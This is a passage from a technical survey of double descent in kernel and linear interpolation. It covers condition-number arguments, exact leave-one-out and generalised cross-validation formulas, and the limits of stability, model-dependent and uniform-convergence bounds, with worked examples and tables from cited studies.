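For nonlinear kernels, Rangamani and colleagues drew inputs from a standard normal distribution in 20 dimensions and exactly fitted the values of exp(−2‖x‖) at those inputs, using either a Gaussian kernel or a polynomial kernel of degree 2. They varied the training set size from 10 to 200 examples. For both kernels, the logarithm of the test error rose with the logarithm of 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K.

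The number of examples could be driving both trends. Adding an example can never raise the smallest eigenvalue of an invertible kernel matrix, so the correlation means that the error rose as the training set grew. The target is also hard to learn. In 20 dimensions exp(−2‖x‖) is nearly always tiny, and always predicting zero has a mean squared error of about e^(−14.3). The plotted errors run from about e^(−14.6) to e^(−13.8) for the Gaussian kernel and from about e^(−14) to e^(−11.5) for the polynomial kernel. The fits were therefore rarely better than predicting zero, and most of the target behaved like noise. The simulation does show that such noise is amplified more as the smallest eigenvalue falls.

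Another simulation raised the share of random labels from 0 to 1. The inputs came from two well-separated Gaussian clouds in 20 dimensions, and a Gaussian kernel fitted 200 of them exactly. Both the norm of the interpolant and its test error rose steeply as more labels were randomised. This supports the paper's intermediate bound, which uses ‖w‖. It does not support the final bound, ‖X†‖‖y‖, which cannot change in this experiment. Randomising the labels does not change the inputs, so X† and the condition number stay the same, and a vector of 200 labels of +1 or −1 always has length √200.

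### Two predictions for nonlinear kernels

The preprint and the revision disagree about which kernels should show double descent.

| | Preprint (2020) | Revised version (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity in the bound | ‖K^½‖ ‖K†‖ cond(K) ‖y‖ | ‖X†‖ ‖y‖ |
| Alternatives to the minimum-norm fit | other coefficients on the training bumps | any interpolant in the kernel's space |
| Double descent expected for | random kernel matrices, with a plot for a Gaussian kernel | linear kernels only |

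The preprint's bound is larger than the revised one by a factor of the cube of the condition number of X, or about 200 at γ = 2. For kernels, the preprint also has no other interpolant to compare with the minimum-norm one, because it considers only combinations of the kernel functions centred at the training points. If K is invertible, only one set of coefficients fits the labels, and if K is singular, all the sets that fit give the same function. The revision works with w instead of the coefficients, so it also includes interpolants outside the span of those kernel functions.

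The preprint bases its prediction on El Karoui's approximation, in which a kernel matrix in high dimensions is the sum of a linear kernel matrix, a constant matrix and a multiple b of the identity. Poggio and colleagues inferred that the spectrum still follows the Marchenko–Pastur law and that the condition number should therefore peak at n = d. The spectrum does keep that shape, but the identity term raises every eigenvalue by b, so none approaches zero at n = d. The constant matrix also adds an eigenvalue that grows in proportion to n. For the kernel e^t in 200 dimensions, the condition number rises without a peak, from about 130 with 100 examples to 280 with 200 and 560 with 400.

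For any kernel whose matrix K stays invertible, the condition number never falls as n grows. Adding an example adds a row and a column to K, and by Cauchy's interlacing theorem this cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue or lower the largest.

Varying d does not produce a peak for the Gaussian kernel either. At a fixed bandwidth, adding an input coordinate multiplies each entry of K by the matching entry of another Gaussian kernel matrix, which has ones on its diagonal. By a theorem of Schur, this cannot widen the range of the eigenvalues, so the condition number cannot rise as d grows.

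Yet the preprint by Rangamani and colleagues reproduces a plot from the earlier note that shows the condition number of a Gaussian kernel matrix with bandwidth parameter 5 peaking at n = d. The exact condition number of the matrix described in the caption cannot peak like that, and it is unclear what produced the peak in the plot.

The revision reverses the prediction and concludes that the test error should have no double descent for nonlinear kernels. It argues that the smallest singular value has a double-descent curve only for linear kernels, because XXᵀ and XᵀX then have the same nonzero eigenvalues. But this eigenvalue argument applies to any kernel with a finite number of features. *Double descent in quantum kernel methods* (2025) places the threshold for such a kernel where the number of training examples equals the number of features.

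The quadratic kernel (1 + x·x′)² in 20 dimensions has 231 features: a constant, 20 coordinates and 210 products of two coordinates. With up to 231 examples, the kernel matrix is normally invertible, and its smallest eigenvalue falls as examples are added. Beyond 231, the matrix has eigenvalues equal to zero, the kernel generally can't fit the data exactly, and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue starts to rise. For standard normal inputs, all the features except the constant are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The exact formulas for equal-variance Gaussian features are therefore a rough guide, even though these features are not independent. They give a noise multiplier of 0.8 at n = 100 examples, 6.7 at n = 200, 3.4 at n = 300 and 1.0 at n = 462. The revised paper's simulation with a quadratic kernel stopped at 200 examples, so it could show the error rising towards a peak but not the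 descent beyond it.

Test error can even peak where the condition number does not. With the kernel t + 0.01t² in high dimensions, the error from noise peaks near n = d (see the section on nonlinear kernels), but the condition number keeps rising with n. Once n exceeds d, the smallest eigenvalues of K come from the weak quadratic features, which have almost no effect on predictions, so the condition number no longer measures how much the noise adds to the test error.

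### Changing the conditioning at a fixed threshold

A better test of whether ill-conditioning causes the peak is to change the conditioning while keeping the numbers of examples and features the same. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, did this with 10 evenly spaced training points and 30 waves of different frequencies, added to the model one at a time.

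When he added the waves in order of frequency, the first ten were slow waves that look similar on the ten training points. X was then nearly singular at p = 10, and the test error between the training points peaked there. When he instead started with ten widely spaced frequencies, which are exactly orthogonal on the training points, all the singular values of X were equal at p = 10 and the sharp peak disappeared. If the true function was made of those ten waves, the test error was lowest at p = 10, the interpolation threshold. With all 30 waves included, both orderings give the same model.

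McKelvey also proved that, for any features, the smallest singular value never rises as features are added below the threshold and never falls as they are added above it. So if ill-conditioning has a worst point, it is at p = n, though how bad it gets there depends on the features.

*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) describes linear regressions in which each useful feature comes with β redundant ones. The redundant features move the peak from n features to n(β + 1), where the number of distinct directions equals n, the number of examples.

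A small singular value produces a large error only if the noise and the new input are both sufficiently aligned with its singular vectors. In McKelvey's formula, the error that noise causes at a new input x is a sum over the singular values s_k. Each term is the product of 1/s_k, the component of the noise along the k-th left singular vector, and the component of Φ(x) along the k-th right singular vector. *Double descent in quantum kernel methods* also finds that three factors have to become large for the error to spike. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* attributes the peak in solvable models to the spectrum of the data together with the effective level of noise. The condition number does not depend on the noise or the new input.

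Chen and Schaeffer (2021) proved in *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices* that the random Fourier feature matrix is well conditioned once the number of features differs from the number of examples by a logarithmic factor in either direction, provided that the input dimension is high enough. The matrix is badly conditioned when the two numbers are equal. In their experiment with 100 examples in 3 dimensions, the condition number and the test error peaked together. Three dimensions are far too few for the theorem to apply, so the experiment suggests that the pattern extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

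Other work provides the lower bounds that the stability argument lacks. In the random Fourier model of Xu and colleagues, the exact risk diverges at p = n even without label noise, because the signal in the unused features acts as noise. Dereziński, Khanna and Mahoney (2020), in *Improved guarantees and a multiple-descent curve for Column Subset Selection*, studied a related problem without labels, in which a few columns of a matrix are used to approximate the rest. They credit Poggio and colleagues with explaining the peak in linear models through the condition number. In their own problem, the error relative to the best possible approximation can have several peaks, where the singular values drop sharply. They proved a matching lower bound, which shows that these peaks are real and not just a result of loose analysis.

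Even where ill-conditioning does cause a peak, the descent after it may not lead to a useful model. In *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, Ullah and Welsh (2024) added predictors of pure noise to a regression with 50 examples. With very many of these predictors, the coefficients shrink to zero and the test error approaches that of a model with no predictors. The error is therefore the same at both ends of the curve and infinite in between, so it must descend a second time. The best model was below the threshold when 25 predictors carried signal but above it when 75 did, because a model needs more predictors than examples to include all 75.

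### Slow training can hide the peak

All these results assume an exact solution. Gradient descent approaches that solution slowly along directions with small eigenvalues, so bad conditioning also delays the fitting of noise.

T steps of gradient descent on half the summed squared error, with step size α, fit a share 1 − (1 − αs)^T of the labels' component along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue s. If the features have equal variances, noise in that direction adds σ²/s to the excess risk of the exact fit. After T steps, it adds σ²/s times the square of the fitted share. This product is at most about 0.41αTσ², however small s is.

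*Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (Liu and Flanigan, 2023) reports experiments that fit this account. In random-feature models trained on MNIST, the condition number always peaked where the number of features equalled the number of examples, but the test error often did not. Unnormalised inputs or small random weights worsened the conditioning but lowered the error peak, and sometimes removed it. Low learning rates and large batches also flattened the peak, because the models near the threshold were still far from an exact fit when training stopped. With a direct solver, which fits the data exactly whatever the conditioning, the error at the threshold was close to that of random guessing.

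Liu and Flanigan cite Rangamani and colleagues as having shown why the error peaks at the threshold, but an upper bound cannot show that. In Liu and Flanigan's own results, worse conditioning means a higher peak for the exact solution if the noise stays the same, but the relation can be reversed for a fixed amount of training.

Incomplete training can also add error. Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, analysed gradient descent from a random starting point with noiseless labels. Their bound on the excess risk contains the factor (1 − αλ)^(2T), where λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. Near the threshold λ is almost zero, so the factor stays close to 1 and part of the random starting point survives in the solution. Their simulations, with 20 examples and up to 100 features, also show a peak in the measured error. However,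 when the features have equal variance and the labels are a noiseless linear function of them, gradient descent with a small step size never gets further from the true w than it was at the start. The error therefore cannot exceed its starting value, so this effect cannot produce the very high peaks that come from amplified noise.

When Liu and Flanigan trained their slow models for ten times as many passes through the data, the missing peaks returned. Recovering a peak usually took 200 to 400 times as much training as reaching zero training error, which is far more than is normal for a large network.

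## Leave-one-out error computed exactly from the training data

We can compute a kernel interpolant's leave-one-out error exactly, so we do not need to bound it. Inverting the kernel matrix once gives the error on every left-out example, without refitting.

### The identity

Suppose K is invertible, and let c = K⁻¹y be the coefficients of the minimum-norm interpolant f̂. Refitting without example i gives a new interpolant f̂_{−i}, whose error on example i is e_i = y_i − f̂_{−i}(x_i).

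Now put example i back, but with the label f̂_{−i}(x_i) instead of y_i. The function f̂_{−i} fits all n of these labels and is a combination of training bumps, so it is their minimum-norm interpolant. Lowering label i by e_i subtracts e_i times column i of K⁻¹ from the coefficients. But f̂_{−i} makes no use of bump i, so its i-th coefficient must be zero, which means c_i − e_i(K⁻¹)_ii = 0. Hence

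e_i = (K⁻¹y)_i / (K⁻¹)_ii

The difference f̂ − f̂_{−i} interpolates labels that are all zero except for e_i at x_i. Its squared norm is e_i²(K⁻¹)_ii, so removing the example moves the solution by

‖f̂ − f̂_{−i}‖ = |(K⁻¹y)_i| / √((K⁻¹)_ii)

The difference f̂ − f̂_{−i} is zero at the other training inputs, so it is orthogonal to the kernel functions centred there and therefore to f̂_{−i}, which is a linear combination of them. By Pythagoras, ‖f̂ − f̂_{−i}‖² = ‖f̂‖² − ‖f̂_{−i}‖².

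A small example has three evenly spaced inputs with labels 1, −1 and 1, and a Laplacian kernel that gives neighbours a similarity of ½ and the outer two a similarity of ¼ to each other.

| Example | Label | c_i | (K⁻¹)_ii | Prediction without it | Error e_i | Squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | 5/3 | 0.8 | −1.8 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

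We can check the middle row by refitting without example 2. The outer bumps then each get the coefficient 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8, and they add up to 0.8 at the middle input. The mean squared error over the three rows is 2.58. Averaged over training sets, this error equals the CVloo stability of the interpolant.

### Where the general bound loses a factor of n

The general stability bound replaces the movement with the norm of the whole solution. By the Pythagorean identity, the expected squared movement for independent examples equals the increase in the expected squared norm when the training set grows from n − 1 to n examples. The squared norm of the whole solution is the total increase over all n examples. If it grows in proportion to n, a single example accounts for 1/n of it, and the bound on the squared error is too large by a factor of n.

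In the equal-variance Gaussian model, noise contributes σ²n/(p − n − 1) to the expected squared norm, so the factor is about n(1 − 1/γ). With 200 examples, the factor is 180 at γ = 10, 100 at γ = 2 and 18 at γ = 1.1. At p = 202 it is 2, because one nearly singular direction then makes up most of the solution, and removing one example can change that direction completely. So this step in the proof is nearly tight at the peak and very loose away from it.

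### Singular kernel matrices

The same argument works for ridge regression with K + λI in place of K, and Stone published a formula for that case in 1974. Hastie and colleagues gave a version for minimum-norm least squares with more features than examples. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, let λ go to zero for kernel matrices of any rank. If K has rank r < n, let P be the projection onto the directions in which K has eigenvalue zero. Then

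e_i = (Py)_i / P_ii

At rank n − 1 there is only one such direction, a unit vector v, and the formula becomes e_i = (v·y)/v_i.

Bachmann and colleagues point out that the formula for invertible K approaches this value smoothly as the smallest eigenvalue goes to zero. The leave-one-out error on a given dataset can therefore stay finite while the condition number grows without limit. For the earlier pair of inputs with Gaussian similarity 0.99, labelled 1 and −1, the condition number is 199 and each left-out prediction misses by 1.99. Raising the similarity to 0.9999 increases the condition number to 19,999, but the miss is still about 2. The function's movement in norm grows from 14 to 141, but little of it shows at the removed input because the other input's bump is almost the same there. A small eigenvalue therefore makes the function unstable in norm but doesn't necessarily produce a large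 leave-one-out error.

### A peak at n − 1

For a large leave-one-out error at rank n − 1, the entries of v matter. Averaging the squared errors gives

(v·y)² · (1/n) Σ 1/v_i²

The squares v_i² add up to 1, so the sum of their reciprocals is at least n², and the leave-one-out error is at least n(v·y)². Bachmann and colleagues assume that the eigenvectors of K form a uniformly random set of orthogonal directions, and they hold the labels fixed at +1 or −1. For large n, v·y is then approximately a standard normal variable z, so the error is at least about nz² and grows at least in proportion to n. The proof needs no random matrix theory.

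The leave-one-out error actually grows faster, and is typically of order n², because a uniformly random v has a few entries very close to zero, which dominate the sum. In the Gaussian linear model, a single noisy fit at the threshold typically has a test error of order n. Exactly at the threshold, the worst few refits can therefore make the leave-one-out error much larger than the test error.

The peak occurs at rank n − 1 because each refit uses n − 1 examples, so the refitted models reach their interpolation threshold there. At lower ranks, P_ii is a sum of several squared entries and rarely comes close to zero. At full rank, the other eigenvalues have a similar damping effect unless the smallest eigenvalue is tiny.

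Bachmann and colleagues stress that the theorem assumes nothing about the distribution of the labels. But its assumption about eigenvectors restricts the labels indirectly, since labels that stay fixed while the eigenvectors vary at random have no relation to the inputs. By contrast, suppose the labels are an exact linear function of n − 1 Gaussian features. The eigenvectors are still uniformly random, but v·y is zero. Every leave-one-out error is also zero, because n − 1 examples determine the function. The theorem therefore describes labels that contain noise, or structure the features cannot represent. Real kernel matrices also violate the assumption in their leading eigenvectors, which depend on the structure of the images, but the proof uses only the last eigenvector, for which randomness is more plausible.

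### Tests on images and pretrained networks

Bachmann and colleagues fitted random ReLU features to 5,000 MNIST images in two classes and varied the number of features. The leave-one-out error followed the test error through the whole double-descent curve, with a peak near 5,000 features. When they randomised all the labels of 2,000 images, accuracy stayed at chance however many features they used, but the leave-one-out and test losses still peaked.

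The threshold depends on the rank of K, which may differ from the number of features. With 100 images, one layer of random features gave full rank at a width of exactly 100. When the features first passed through a random layer of 10 units, the next layer had to be wider than 100 for K to have full rank.

They also used the neural tangent kernel of a five-layer network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Leave-one-out loss and accuracy were close to their test values with as few as about 500 examples, and very close with 20,000. The agreement held as they replaced a growing share of the 20,000 labels with random ones. In that experiment they measured error against the original labels, by adding the difference between the original and the noisy label to each e_i. Someone who has only the noisy labels cannot make this correction, and can estimate only the error on new labels that are equally noisy.

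The last experiment used image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with only the top layer refitted on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The comparison networks had random weights in the lower layers and were refitted in the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Pretrained, test | Pretrained, leave-one-out | Random, test | Random, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
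| ResNet18 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 37.7 | 37.1 |
| AlexNet | 57.6 | 58.2 | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| VGG16 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 51.7 | 49.9 |

The largest gap is 1.8 points. The features were learned from ImageNet, so removing a CIFAR-10 image would not have changed them. If the lower layers had been trained on the same 10,000 images, the formula would have missed each image's influence on the features, and the estimate might have been too optimistic, as Bachmann and colleagues had worried.

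### Generalised cross-validation

Generalised cross-validation, or GCV, replaces each (K⁻¹)_ii by the average of all n. Without a penalty, the estimate is

GCV = (1/n) Σ c_i² / ((1/n) tr K⁻¹)²

In the three-point example it is 2.72, compared with a leave-one-out error of 2.58.

A model with no training error still contains information about its test error. With a small penalty λ, ridge regression misses label i by about λc_i, so the coefficients measure how quickly training errors would appear if we introduced a penalty. The factor λ cancels from the ratio that gives the leave-one-out error.

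This works in the Gaussian linear model. If the labels are pure noise and p > n, c_i² averages about σ²p/(p − n)³ and (K⁻¹)_ii averages about 1/(p − n). GCV is then about σ²p/(p − n) = σ² + σ²/(γ − 1), the noise in a new label plus the variance of the fit.

Proofs of this agreement differ in whether they cover a penalty of exactly zero. Hastie and colleagues assumed features of equal variance and a true coefficient vector with no preferred direction, and their convergence is uniform only over ranges of λ that exclude zero. Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, removed both restrictions. Their labels are a linear function of the features plus noise, the covariance eigenvalues lie between two positive constants, and p/n tends to γ. Both GCV and leave-one-out error then converge to the test error of the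 model fitted to the data at hand, uniformly over penalties down to any fixed value above

−(√γ − 1)² r_min

where r_min is the lower limit on the covariance eigenvalues. This range includes zero, and even some negative penalties, unless γ = 1. The guarantee therefore covers ordinary least squares below the threshold and the minimum-norm interpolant above it, but not the threshold itself.

Patil, Rinaldo and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimating Functionals of the Out-of-Sample Error Distribution in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, later extended both estimators to the whole distribution of test errors. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, allowed the true function to be nonlinear, provided that the mean squared error of its best linear approximation goes to zero. For example, the function may have a spike of height p if an input lands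 on it with probability 1/p³. Shinkyu also excludes γ = 1.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved the strongest guarantee for nonlinear kernels. Under the same conditions as their formula for the test error, GCV is close to the test error uniformly over a range of penalties that includes zero.

In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) proved a bound for GCV that needs far fewer assumptions about the target, but its error term is of order 1/(λ√n), so the bound gives no guarantee for interpolants. Their main contribution is experimental. They built kernels whose features are the derivatives of a residual network's output with respect to its parameters, using both pretrained networks and networks with random weights. They compared predicted and actual errors on five image datasets, over many sample sizes and penalties. More than 90% of GCV's predictions were within 0.09 of the actual error,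 though accuracy was slightly lower for small penalties. The correlation with the actual error was between 0.98 and 1.00 for GCV, and between −0.48 and −0.79 for a measure based on the norm of the solution, so larger norms tended to go with smaller errors.

### A bound on classification mistakes

The norm does give a guarantee if we remove examples in sequence, as Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, showed. Let f̂_i be the minimum-norm interpolant of the first i examples, and let s_i be the distance from the i-th bump to the span of the earlier ones. The identity gives

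(y_i − f̂_{i−1}(x_i))² = s_i² (‖f̂_i‖² − ‖f̂_{i−1}‖²)

Since s_i² is at most κ², the largest value of K(x, x), adding up all n equations cancels every norm except the last:

Σ (y_i − f̂_{i−1}(x_i))² ≤ κ²‖f̂_n‖²

If the labels are +1 and −1, a prediction with the wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1. The right-hand side therefore also bounds the number of mistakes on any data sequence the kernel can fit. In the three-point example, the squared errors are 1, 2.25 and 2.25, and their sum of 5.5 is below the bound of 7.

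Summing the movements avoids losing the factor of n. For pure noise of variance 1, with 200 examples and 400 features, κ²‖f̂‖²/n is about 2 if we again take κ² = p. The true average error over the sequence is about 1.4, while the general stability bound was 2,300.

For independent examples, Liang and Recht show that the expected value of κ²‖f̂‖²/n bounds the error rate of at least one classifier in the sequence. A similar bound holds for the average of all the predictors. To bound the final classifier's error, they have to assume that expected error never rises as examples are added. Double descent can violate this assumption, since more data can make predictions worse near the threshold.

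The bound is useful when the norm grows slowly. In one example, the two classes are Gaussian clouds in 2n dimensions, with centres two units apart and noise vectors of length about 1. The interpolants make at most about eight mistakes, however large n is. But the noise is spread over so many dimensions that the clouds hardly overlap along the line between their centres, so the labels are almost noise-free.

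Liang and Recht leave open which regression problems have a squared norm that grows more slowly than n. Their inequality rules out this slower growth when the labels are noisy and the kernel is bounded. Every prediction of a new label has an expected squared error of at least σ², so the expected value of κ²‖f̂‖² is at least nσ². Similarly, if 10% of balanced labels are flipped at random, every predictor has an expected squared error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The bound on the error rate therefore cannot fall below 36%, although the best classifier is wrong only 10% of the time.

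Even without much label noise, the bound can move in the opposite direction to the test error. When Wei and colleagues fitted Fashion-MNIST exactly with a kernel from an untrained ResNet-18, ‖f̂‖/√n rose as they added data, while the test error fell.

### Estimating the curve and explaining it

Leave-one-out error and GCV reproduce the double-descent curve because they are computed from the labels and the kernel matrix of each fitted model. They measure how unstable a model is on given data. To predict where the error will peak before fitting any model, we need information about the data distribution, such as the quantities used in the exact learning curves for kernels. Bachmann and colleagues' theorem also predicts a peak only because it adds an assumption about the eigenvectors.

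Wei and colleagues found that GCV correctly estimated the errors of their kernels but did not show why pretraining helped, so they examined the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pretraining made the eigenvalues fall more slowly, roughly as i^(−1.27) instead of i^(−1.54). That alone would have slowed learning, but pretraining also placed more of the variation in the labels along the kernel's strong components. Using both effects, they predicted that the error of tuned ridge regression would fall as n^(−0.18) with pretraining and n^(−0.07) without it. The measured exponents were −0.16 and −0.06.

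## What stability and other bounds cannot explain

Leave-one-out error estimates how well a fitted interpolant predicts, whereas a classical guarantee proves in advance that the test error will be low. Several standard kinds of guarantee are impossible for interpolants of noisy labels.

### Uniform stability fails at the training inputs

If one training label changes from y_i to y_i′, an interpolant's prediction at x_i changes by exactly |y_i − y_i′|, because it fits whichever label it is given. Its squared loss on the original example (x_i, y_i) rises from 0 to (y_i − y_i′)². The two training sets are identical without example i, so removing it from at least one of them must change this loss by at least half that amount. The uniform stability β is therefore at least (y_i − y_i′)²/2 for every training set size n, which is 2 if the labels can be 1 or −1.

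Noise matters to the argument only because it allows both labels to occur at the same input. Ridge regression can still be uniformly stable because, when the label at x_i changes, its prediction there moves by only a fraction of that change. The fraction is the i-th diagonal entry of K(K + λI)⁻¹, which is 1 for an interpolant.

Changing the i-th label changes the prediction at a new input x by w_i(x) times the change in the label, where w(x) = K⁻¹k(x) as before. The squared change, averaged over the n choices of label, is therefore proportional to (1/n) Σ w_i(x)². In the earlier example with 100 training examples and 10,000 weak features, Σ w_i(x)² averages about 0.02. Flipping a label from 1 to −1 then moves the prediction by 2 at that training input but by about 0.03 at a typical new input. New inputs rarely fall in the region where the changes are large, so those changes have little effect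 on measures of stability that average over new inputs.

Average stability also doesn't show that fitting noise is harmless. That requires Σ w_i(x)² to go to zero, whereas the average squared change goes to zero whenever the sum grows more slowly than n, as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule.

Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, states a related limit on stability arguments that follow the whole course of training. Katende compares two training runs that make the same random choices on datasets differing in one example. Suppose the distance between the two predictors after step t + 1 is at most a_t times their distance after step t, plus b_t. Applying this inequality at every step bounds the final distance, and with it the gap between training and test error. By Katende's theorem, this bound exceeds a constant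 on a fixed share of datasets for some interpolating methods with small excess risk.

Katende only sketches the proof, relying on benign overfitting in linear regression without deriving the constants. The label-change argument can complete the proof. Katende's distance must bound the difference in loss at every point, including the training inputs, so two functions that fit different labels at x_i cannot be close. The limit therefore applies to every interpolant of noisy labels, whether or not it predicts well.

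### Guarantees computed from the learned function

Instead of using stability, we could look for any formula that computes a bound on the learned function's excess risk from the function itself. Bartlett and Long (2020) proved in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that every such formula is sometimes very loose for minimum-norm linear regression.

Their theorem concerns bounds ε(f̂, n, δ), which depend only on the learned function, the number of examples and the permitted probability of failure δ. The bound must hold for every distribution whose inputs and labels have tails no heavier than a standard normal distribution's. For a fixed function, increasing n by a factor of up to two must also not raise the bound by more than a constant factor. Any bound that falls as n grows meets this last condition.

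For every such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the interpolant's excess risk is at most a constant times 1/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ. But for most values of n, the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

The proof starts from a benign problem with about n² Gaussian features, one of which is much stronger than the rest. Bartlett and Long draw 2n inputs from this distribution and treat them as the entire population. Every training or test case is one of these 2n inputs, chosen at random, with a fresh noisy label. The training set contains about 1.39n cases. The exact number follows a Poisson distribution, which makes the number of times each input appears independent of the others. On average, half of the inputs never appear in the training set, 35% appear once and 15% appear more than once.

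If an input appeared once in the training data, the learned function returns that input's noisy label whenever the input appears again, which adds σ² to the error. The excess risk on this finite population is therefore at least about 0.35σ², however large n is.

If an input appears several times with different labels, no function can fit them all, and the least-squares solution passes through their average. The learned function therefore depends only on the distinct inputs and their average labels. There are about n distinct inputs, and they are independent draws from the original Gaussian distribution. Drawing about n fresh Gaussian inputs and giving each one the average of a random number of noisy labels would produce learned functions with exactly the same distribution. In that version of the problem, new inputs never coincide with training inputs, and overfitting is benign.

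A bound that depends only on f̂ and n cannot be used to distinguish the two problems. To be valid on the finite population, it must usually be at least 0.35σ², so it must also be of that order on the benign problem. The condition on how the bound changes with n is needed because the two training sets differ in size, 1.39n against n.

The theorem covers bounds based on the norm of f̂ or any other measure of its smoothness, however they are proved. It does not cover bounds that use the input distribution, such as those based on effective ranks, or bounds that use the training data. On the finite population, about 28% of the training examples repeat an earlier input, and the training error is about 0.28σ² instead of zero. We could tell which problem we have from either fact. The theorem does not apply to leave-one-out error or generalised cross-validation, because they use the training inputs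 and labels, or to the CVloo bound based on singular values, which is loose for other reasons.

Still, the training inputs may give little information about the distribution. Bartlett and Long point out that when overfitting is benign, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance are very poor estimates of the true eigenvalues. All but the few largest sample eigenvalues are within a constant factor of each other.

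### Uniform convergence

Classical theory usually relies on uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to test error for every function in a class at once. When the class is too rich for this to hold, the usual remedy is to consider only the functions that the learning method is likely to produce. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) showed that uniform convergence can fail even for the smallest class containing those functions.

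Their simplest example is a linear classifier with labels y = 1 or −1. Each input has a signal part, 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part made of D Gaussian coordinates with a total variance of 32. One gradient step from zero gives the weights w = Σ y_i x_i. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 towards the correct label. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation √(1024n/D), which is about 1 if D = 1,000n, so the classifier is almost always right. For a training input, w also contains that input's own noise, which adds about 32 towards the correct label.

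If we reverse the sign of the noise part of every training input, the score becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered dataset is as likely as the original. Uniform convergence lets us discard a small set of unlikely datasets, but we have to discard the same ones for every function. Some original dataset and its altered version must therefore both remain. The classifier learned from the original has almost no test error but 100% error on the altered version, so no uniform bound on the gap can be much below 1.

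Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points, even with about 60,000 of them. For five-layer networks on MNIST, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the size of the training set, while published bounds based on the weights grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

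Bartlett and Long object that in these examples a good classifier does badly on one particular dataset, whereas a guarantee of good prediction only has to exclude a bad classifier that does well on its training data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result covers only two-sided bounds, but add that existing techniques give bounds of this kind. They suggest algorithmic stability as an alternative.

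### Uniform convergence over interpolants

We can avoid this problem by considering only functions that fit the actual training data exactly. In the example above, the classifier learned from the original data is then never compared with the altered dataset, because it does not fit that dataset. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) proves that this approach works in one setting where no ordinary uniform convergence bound could show consistency.

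Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with Gaussian inputs of any covariance Σ. With high probability, every w that fits the training labels exactly and has norm at most B satisfies

test error ≤ (1 + η) B² tr(Σ)/n

where B is at least the norm of the true coefficients w* and η goes to zero as n grows. The expression resembles Liang and Recht's κ²‖f̂‖²/n, but their result bounds the average error of a sequence of predictors. This one applies to the final interpolant and to every other interpolant of similar norm.

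To recover benign overfitting, Koehler and colleagues also need an upper bound on the norm. They set aside a few strong directions and let T be the total variance of the rest. If the remaining variance is spread over many more than n directions, the minimum-norm solution has norm at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T). Only T then enters the error bound in place of tr(Σ), which gives

test error ≤ about (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))²

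This bound tends to σ² if ‖w*‖²T/n goes to zero, which essentially reproduces the earlier consistency theorem. It must have no constant factor in front, because a factor of 1.1 would leave an excess risk of 0.1σ² even in the limit. The bound also covers interpolants whose norm is only close to the minimum. In the benign limit, an interpolant whose norm is 10% larger than the minimum has a test error of at most 1.21σ².

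We can compare the expression ‖ŵ‖² tr(Σ)/n with the exact test error in the equal-variance Gaussian model, where tr(Σ) = p. For large n and p, the general theorem of Koehler and colleagues makes it an upper bound. By the earlier formula for the norm, its expected value is r² + σ²p/(p − n − 1). For n = 200, σ² = 1 and r² = 5 this gives:

| Features p | Exact test error | Norm bound |
|---|---|---|
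| 220 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 2000 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

The norm bound therefore falls with the true error after the peak and is far tighter than the CVloo bound based on singular values, which exceeded n everywhere. But it keeps falling between 400 and 2,000 features, where the true error rises. It also never drops below 6, the error of always predicting zero, so it cannot show that the interpolant has learned anything.

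Koehler and colleagues explain why their bound is consistent with Bartlett and Long's theorem. The theorem rules out bounds on the excess risk that ignore the training error, whereas their bound is on the test error and requires the training error to be zero. Without knowing σ², we cannot tell how much of their bound is excess risk.

The constant in the refined bound may be as large as 66. At that value, with one strong direction and 95% confidence, the guarantee would need more than 30,000 examples to apply. The inputs must also be Gaussian, which rules out most kernels. Koehler and colleagues expect a similar bound to hold more widely but leave that open.

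Their method also works for other norms. They gave the first proof, for Gaussian inputs and noisy labels, that the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients is consistent. However, the number of features has to grow faster than exponentially in n, and the error falls slowly.

### Stability of interpolating networks

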